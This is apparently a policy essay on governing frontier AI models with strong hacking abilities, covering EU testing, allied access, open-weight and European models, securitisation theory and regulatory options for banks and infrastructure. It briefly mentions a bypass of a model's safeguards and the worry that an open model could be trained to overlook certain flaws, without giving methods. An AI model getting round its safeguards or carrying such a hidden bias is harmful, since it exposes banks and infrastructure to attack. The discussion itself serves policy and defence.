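Governments can share what they learn from testing, as the UK AISI does by publishing its results. The EU is now building up its own testing. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the European Commission's AI Office has chosen two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone, and France's national testing laboratory to develop standard tests of hacking ability. This could lead to compulsory audits before developers offer their most capable models in the EU. If these audits delayed releases in Europe, they would lengthen the wait that defenders already complain about.

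Tests of this kind measure how dangerous a model is, but they don't identify which of a bank's programs has a flaw. To find such flaws, a central bank or an industry body could set up one vetted laboratory that uses the model to search the payment software many banks share. The developer would have one account to monitor instead of hundreds, and small banks would benefit without hiring specialists. But the banks would have to hand over their code, and anyone who broke into the laboratory would find a list of unrepaired flaws for the whole sector. In the Bank of England speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) called on central banks to cooperate globally on AI, and a laboratory that served several countries would need such cooperation.

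#### Make agreements with allies

OpenAI has gone furthest in working with allied governments. In November it announced that it was giving core NATO institutions access to its cyber models through Daybreak, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. It was already working with ENISA and the national cybersecurity agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine uses its tools to protect civilian infrastructure. Such arrangements can start quickly, but they tend to favour large countries and depend on the company's goodwill. They also don't bind the US government, whose June letter covered both allies and adversaries.

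A firmer agreement would have to come from Washington. US export rules already let companies send some sensitive goods to close allies without a separate licence, and a similar exception for vetted defenders could let them keep using the models during a dispute like June's. The United States would give up some control and would have to trust its allies' checks on who uses the models.

In Venice, Lagarde proposed a broader approach based on international rules modelled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties, according to The Next Web (2026). In Frankfurt, she argued that even rival powers have a common interest in keeping the most advanced models out of the wrong hands while preserving access for defenders of critical infrastructure, as Boursorama's *IA : Lagarde appelle l'Europe à développer ses propres capacités technologiques* reports. Under the nuclear treaty, most countries similarly agreed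 to forgo nuclear weapons but kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Compliance would be harder to verify for AI, because inspectors can account for uranium but a model file can be copied without removing the original.

#### Build European models

A European model would protect its users from an American cut-off, but Europe starts far behind. The French company Mistral is the only prominent developer of such models based in the EU. Stan (2026) reports in *Lagarde* that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing power for AI and Europe 5%. Closing that gap would take years and a great deal of money, much of which would go to American chip makers. Lagarde also wants Europe to become an indispensable part of the AI supply chain, which would give it bargaining power even if its models stayed behind.

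Some banks have begun to diversify their AI suppliers. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO signed a partnership with Mistral in August, according to *Sovereign AI in Banking*, a post by Cognizant, a consulting company that sells services in this area. A less capable European model could still be worth having as a reserve. A bank could search its code for vulnerabilities with an American model while it has access to one, and use the European model for work that must not be interrupted.

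#### Use open-weight models

An open-weight model protects a bank from having its access cut off, and the bank can run it on its own computers without sending its code elsewhere. But the best open models still trail the restricted ones, particularly at writing difficult exploits.

Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. US regulators have asked banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology, so a European bank with American business may have to justify using one. Running the model on an isolated machine stops it from sending data out, but the bank would find it hard to tell whether the developer had trained it to overlook certain flaws. Searching the same code with a second model from another country would catch some of the flaws the first was trained to overlook, at little extra cost. A bank that does this has roughly the tools that the intruder in South Korea had, and can use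 them to search its own systems before an attacker does.

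## What government role does each concern support?

National security, financial stability and infrastructure protection all give governments a reason to care about frontier models. Officials often cite the three together, but they support different government roles, and a measure that serves one can undermine another.

### One flaw in banking software

Suppose a developer lets the US government test a new model in March 2027, before anyone else outside the company has it. On the fifth day, testers at the NSA use it to find a flaw in a program that 300 banks in 20 countries use to send payment instructions. An intruder could use the flaw to stop or redirect a bank's payments. The small German company that makes the program would need three weeks to write a patch, and the banks would need another four weeks to test and install it.

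An official responsible for national security would want very few people to know about the flaw, because anyone who knows might leak it. Banks in rival countries run the program too, so the NSA might want to use the flaw before telling the company. The official would also prefer to share such a dangerous model only with Americans who hold security clearances, which rules out the German programmers.

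A bank supervisor would worry less about the flaw than about what happens if somebody exploits it. Without seeing the faulty code, she could find out which banks depend on the program, whether they could send payments some other way, and how long other banks could manage without the money. She would also call her counterparts in Frankfurt and London, because a foreign bank that stops paying leaves American banks short of cash.

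An official at CISA would want the German company to get the model at once, so its programmers could check their patch and look for similar mistakes in the rest of the program. If the flaw is in a free component that the company built into its program, software used by hospitals and water utilities may have the same flaw, and their suppliers would also need the model.

| | National security | Financial stability | Infrastructure protection |
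|---|---|---|---|
| Agency with most to contribute | The NSA | Central banks and bank supervisors | CISA and its foreign counterparts |
| Who should hear of the flaw first | A few cleared officials | Supervisors in every affected country, without the technical details | The maker of the software |
| Who should get the model | Trusted users, perhaps only citizens | Firms whose failure would spread, in any country | As many competent defenders as possible |
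| Main remedy | Secrecy and control over access | Supervision and recovery plans | Patches, and help with installing them |

Officials can avoid much of the conflict by keeping the details secret only while the company writes the patch. Suppose each bank that knows the details has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, and attackers with a similar model have a 5% chance per month of finding the flaw on their own. Telling all 300 banks on the first day would create a 26% chance of a leak. If officials tell only the German company, the chance that attackers find the flaw during the three weeks is less than 4%. But if the NSA kept the flaw for its own use for a year, that chance would rise to 46%.

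The NSA could therefore tell the company immediately, and the developer could give the company the model. Supervisors could warn banks to have staff ready for an urgent update, and the details would come out with the patch. This plan fails if the NSA insists on keeping the flaw secret, or if nationality limits on access to the model shut out the only people who can repair the flaw. Either measure would leave American banks less safe in the name of national security, and the June order doesn't prevent either one.

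Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in an article on the website of the advocacy group Encode that CISA, the civilian agency, should have had early access to Mythos so that it could coordinate the defence of critical infrastructure. She suggests that advising developers before a release could be a better role for regulators than a veto. Advice would be enough in the invented case, where the developer is cooperative and the urgent task is repair, but a veto matters when a developer wants to release a model before the repairs are done.

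The financial authorities have mostly asked for preparation rather than control over models. The IMF wants government, companies and other affected groups to respond together. According to Muncaster, the FSB asked financial firms and their technology providers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once. The ESRB concluded that no existing framework fully deals with the risk, and that AI companies, software makers, open-source maintainers, banks and authorities would all have to help fix it. A central bank knows better than any developer which failures would spread, but it has no special ability to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release.

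### What happens when officials call something a security threat

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that labelling an issue "security" changes what governments can do about it. In the process they called securitisation, someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a state or an economy. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can take measures that ordinary politics would not permit, such as acting in secret or without debate. If the audience doesn't accept it, the speaker has made only a "securitising move".

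According to the theory, labeling an issue a security threat has effects of its own, whether or not the threat is real. Buzan and his co-authors generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where opponents can question both the danger and the response.

The export-control letter of 12 June fits this account well. When a regulator recalls a car, it normally applies a published standard and shows the maker its evidence. Anthropic got a deadline of hours and a threat of penalties, but no written reasons. Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of export-control powers of this kind, and the Institute for Law & AI calls the decision unprecedented. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), a statement by security researchers, accepts that states may regulate their companies but asks for a "more grounded and transparent process". In the theory's terms, the researchers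 wanted the matter returned to ordinary politics. The theory also helps explain why the White House could keep its testing framework private with little resistance.

Securitisation explains other events of 2026 poorly. It works by persuading an audience, but Lutnick's letter made no public case, and David Sacks compared the bypass to a cyber weapon only afterwards. Officials seeking exceptional powers were unlikely to get a better opportunity than the weeks after the Mythos announcement. According to the Institute for Law & AI, senior officials considered compulsory licensing of the kind the Food and Drug Administration applies to medicines. Trump instead signed an order that rules out licensing, and the White House later exempted open-weight models from testing.

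The financial authorities are another poor fit. Bailey and the ESRB described the danger in grave terms but asked for backups, recovery tests and better registers of suppliers. The political scientist Olaf Corry proposed the term "riskification" for this kind of response in a 2012 article about climate policy. Officials who treat something as a risk try to change the conditions that make harm possible, which usually leads to long-term planning rather than emergency powers.

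Securitisation theory gives legislators reason to ask, about any emergency power, who has to see the evidence, when the power ends, and who can overrule the official using it. The theory can't determine whether Fable 5 was dangerous enough to withdraw, because that depends on how widely Amazon's bypass worked.

### What would justify control over access?

Governments have some information that AI developers lack. The NSA may know which security flaws foreign intelligence services are using, and bank supervisors know which banks couldn't survive a day without incoming payments. This is a good reason for officials to advise developers and test models, but by itself it doesn't justify a veto, since officials could pass on what they know.

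Harm to third parties is a stronger reason for compulsion. A developer earns the revenue from a release, while a hospital that has never dealt with the company may suffer a resulting attack. Even when developers ignore some of the harm, a government should intervene only if its agency is competent and independent enough to do better, and if the benefit outweighs the harm to defenders and innovation.

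#### Letting developers decide

Supporters of leaving release decisions to developers argue that developers know their models best and can change a filter in hours, while legislators need years to change a law. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April even though no law required it, which is good evidence for this view. The approach also does little to hinder defenders, at least those to whom the developer grants access.

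But a developer judges its own product under commercial pressure, lacks the government's information, and can't stop a rival from releasing a similar model. Even OpenAI, which would keep most of its freedom under this approach, no longer defends it. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calls the present arrangement a "fragmented system of private governance" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

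Defenders of the approach can answer that lawsuits would make developers take more account of the harm. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills that would let victims of AI hacking sue developers and operators. Liability works better for accidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, where logs showed whose agents were responsible, than for criminal attacks. A South Korean bank would struggle to prove how much of its loss came from each model the attacker used, and no AI company could pay for the losses in a systemic crisis.

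#### Refusing to slow down

The Trump administration objects to stronger controls mainly on the grounds that they would make the United States lose its lead over China. After several AI executives called for a slower pace in September, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them. He also called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

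The argument about the lead is serious. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the frontier on hacking tasks by four to seven months, and a 30-day delay would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. Officials may also know more than developers do about Chinese progress, and refusing new powers prevents the government from misusing them.

The best reply has two parts. A lead protects the country only if defenders use it to fix security flaws, and officials can test a model while the developer runs its own checks. The argument also leaves out the harm to outsiders if a release goes wrong. Trump used the word "hoax" for an AI takeover, which is a different danger from the hacking that his own order addresses.

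The administration has not followed its position consistently. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* describes the June restrictions on Anthropic and the request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 as a de facto licensing scheme. The advocacy group wants stronger regulation, which gives it a motive to describe them this way, but developers did have to wait for officials who applied no published standard. Such waits can slow innovation as much as a formal licence does, and companies can't plan for them.

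#### Voluntary testing

Voluntary testing lets the government learn what a model can do without giving it a veto it could abuse, and a test that doesn't delay the release does defenders almost no harm. The NSA is highly competent at judging hacking skill, but its independence is more doubtful because it can also exploit the flaws it finds.

Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, welcome the programme but want several additions. They would let qualified outsiders run tests, because government staff may not keep up with the number of models. They would also keep a reserve of experts who already have security clearances and could help in an emergency. They want tests to cover models that a company uses only internally, since companies use their most capable models themselves before releasing them. The most important addition for potential victims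 is that the framework would state how developers must respond to test findings before passing a model on.

Without such a rule, a developer can learn from the NSA that its model is dangerous and release it anyway. Supporters can point out that the developers of the leading American models have cooperated so far, but most of them also want federal contracts. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order leaves agencies room to create incentives for taking part. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked the administration to create a strong one by denying government contracts to developers whose models fail a review, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

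### Making review compulsory

OpenAI moved towards supporting mandatory rules during 2026. In June, its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework based on state safety laws, with CAISI as the main federal institution. In September, Lehane asked Congress for mandatory national rules that depend on what a model can do, and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

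The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identifies a weakness in the June blueprint. Testing by CAISI would be mandatory, but the centre couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline. Suppose the centre has enough staff to test ten models a year and developers submit 25. Developers would then release 15 models untested, so the staff shortage would become a safety problem. If the centre had a veto and no deadline, those 15 models would wait in a queue that was 18 months long by the end of the year, which would delay everyone who needs them, including defenders.

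Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues that the government should be able to refuse a release, puts the centre's budget at $15 million and calls it inadequate. The Associated Press reported $10 million. With either budget, Congress would have to pay for far more testers before it could responsibly require their approval for a release.

#### Supervising developers like banks

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) sets out a more detailed proposal. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish a safety plan covering five areas, including hacking. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these plans and could never lower the level of protection.

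Government examiners would then check whether a company follows its plan and whether the plan is good enough. The group modeled this on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. Private auditors could later do some of the checks on whether a company follows its plan, but they would never judge whether the plan is good enough. Developers would also report confidentially every quarter on how far AI has automated their own research. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

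Supervising a company has an advantage over testing one model at a time, because permanent examiners would notice when the company gives a tested model new tools or trains it further, as OpenAI did to make GPT-6 Cyber. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) points out that a system's abilities depend on the model, the tools around it and the computing power behind it.

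Bank supervision is an imperfect model, however. The Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had noticed weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Private auditing raises another problem, because a company may choose a lenient auditor. Before the 2008 crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities while being paid by the issuers. To address this problem, the plan lets the government assign a second auditor once enough auditors exist, and it permanently reserves some examinations for the government.

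Critics often object that large companies support regulation because it burdens smaller rivals more. Lehane answers that the rules should apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable systems. The spending threshold in the advocacy group's plan has the same effect. But a threshold that exempts small developers will also miss a capable model that was cheap to train. An American law can also hardly bind the Chinese developers of models like the one the attacker in South Korea mainly used.

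#### What Congress might pass

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took a similar approach in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. The bill would require developers to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment, according to the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

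Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They are short of the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster, and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. Any compulsory scheme therefore needs Republican support. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to make it stricter, and Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

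### A power to block a release

Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe deployments, but only on technical grounds. If officials do nothing, a developer can release a model under a blocking power but not under a licensing system. For a model that defenders need, a blocking power therefore does less harm than a licence, provided officials notice a dangerous release in time.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes stricter conditions, under which an emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would remain in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. The government would have to show substantial evidence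 of present or imminent severe harm.

If this rule had applied in June, Lutnick's order would have lapsed at 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June unless officials had gone to court. In court, they would have had to show a judge what Amazon's bypass could do on difficult targets, which was the main point in dispute. They might have won, but Anthropic would have seen the reasons for the order within days, and the government's quarrel with the company over military uses would not have counted as evidence.

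American judges already decide technical cases with the help of experts, and they can examine classified evidence behind closed doors. These practices address two objections officials could raise, that judges know little about AI safeguards and that a hearing would reveal the bypass. The requirement for severe and imminent harm is a bigger problem, because a model that makes many small attacks easier may never meet it, even if the total damage is large.

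A law that lets officials block a model would also have to say how serious a bypass of the model's safeguards must be before they may act, perhaps using a scale like the one Anthropic has proposed. In its June statement, Anthropic argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. The company has an obvious interest in a high threshold, but it is probably right that no current safeguard is perfect. A threshold would protect third parties without giving hostile officials an excuse to intervene over any bypass.

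### Supervising AI companies as suppliers

Financial authorities could oversee AI companies without deciding who may use a model. Under DORA, the EU can designate a technology supplier as critical if many financial firms depend on it and couldn't easily replace it. European supervisors can then demand documents, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses to cooperate, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue every day for up to six months. For a company with annual revenue of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be about €820,000 a day.

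The recommendations are not binding, but as a last resort national authorities can order banks to stop using the supplier. Britain's regime for critical third parties, which Parliament created in 2023, is similar. The Treasury chooses which suppliers the regime covers. The Bank of England and the FCA can then set rules for them and, in serious cases, ban them from serving financial firms.

This role suits supervisors well. They know which banks rely on which suppliers, which no AI developer can see in full, and they are more independent of the AI industry than a technology ministry that wants to promote it. They know less about AI, but checking backups and outage plans requires little knowledge of how a model works. DORA also requires banks to plan how they would leave a supplier of important services. Such a plan would help after another American cut-off but couldn't prevent one.

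These laws cover only dependence on suppliers. They can help if a bank's AI supplier fails, but they don't address an intruder who uses that supplier's model to attack the bank. They wouldn't apply to a developer whose model no bank uses, however useful criminals found it. A supervisor could reasonably reply that other laws should deal with that danger, since regulating hacking tools is outside a central bank's expertise.

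#### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates models directly by requiring providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating a model, requiring the provider to restrict its availability on the EU market or withdraw it, and fining the provider up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ESRB sees the Act as one possible way to deal with its concerns, because the Act also applies to foreign providers once their models are on the EU market.

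The Act is more open than the American programme because its criteria are public and a provider can challenge the Commission in court. But it can only bar models from Europe, not make developers offer them there, and European banks complain that they can't get the most capable ones. If compliance is expensive, a developer may serve American defenders first and Europeans later, and an attacker elsewhere can still use a model that Europe has banned. The EU's strongest leverage is the size of its market, which few developers would give up over a safety test. That leverage is weakest with restricted models such as Mythos, which earn less from general sales.

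### Open release as defence

Supporters of open release would give defenders everywhere the same model on the same day. The Lisbon bank and a small water utility's supplier would not need permission, no government could cut off their access, and nobody would have to trust the NSA or a developer to choose the right partners. Lehane calls open models part of the solution in cybersecurity, especially for users who must keep their data on their own computers. He adds that most of them compete on cost, speed and control rather than at the frontier. His argument is a good reason not to restrict ordinary open models, but it hardly supports publishing the weights of a model like Mythos.

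Publishing those weights would also help attackers on the first day, long before maintainers and plant operators could finish their repairs. Supporters of publication can answer that repairs are slow partly because so few maintainers have the model to help them draft patches. Wider access would help with drafting, but people would still have to review the patches, and plants would still have to stop to install them.

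The objection weakens as a model ages. Once another open-weight model can do the same things, publishing the older American model's weights adds little to what attackers have. It would give defenders a model they can keep permanently and give banks that hesitate to run a Chinese model an alternative.
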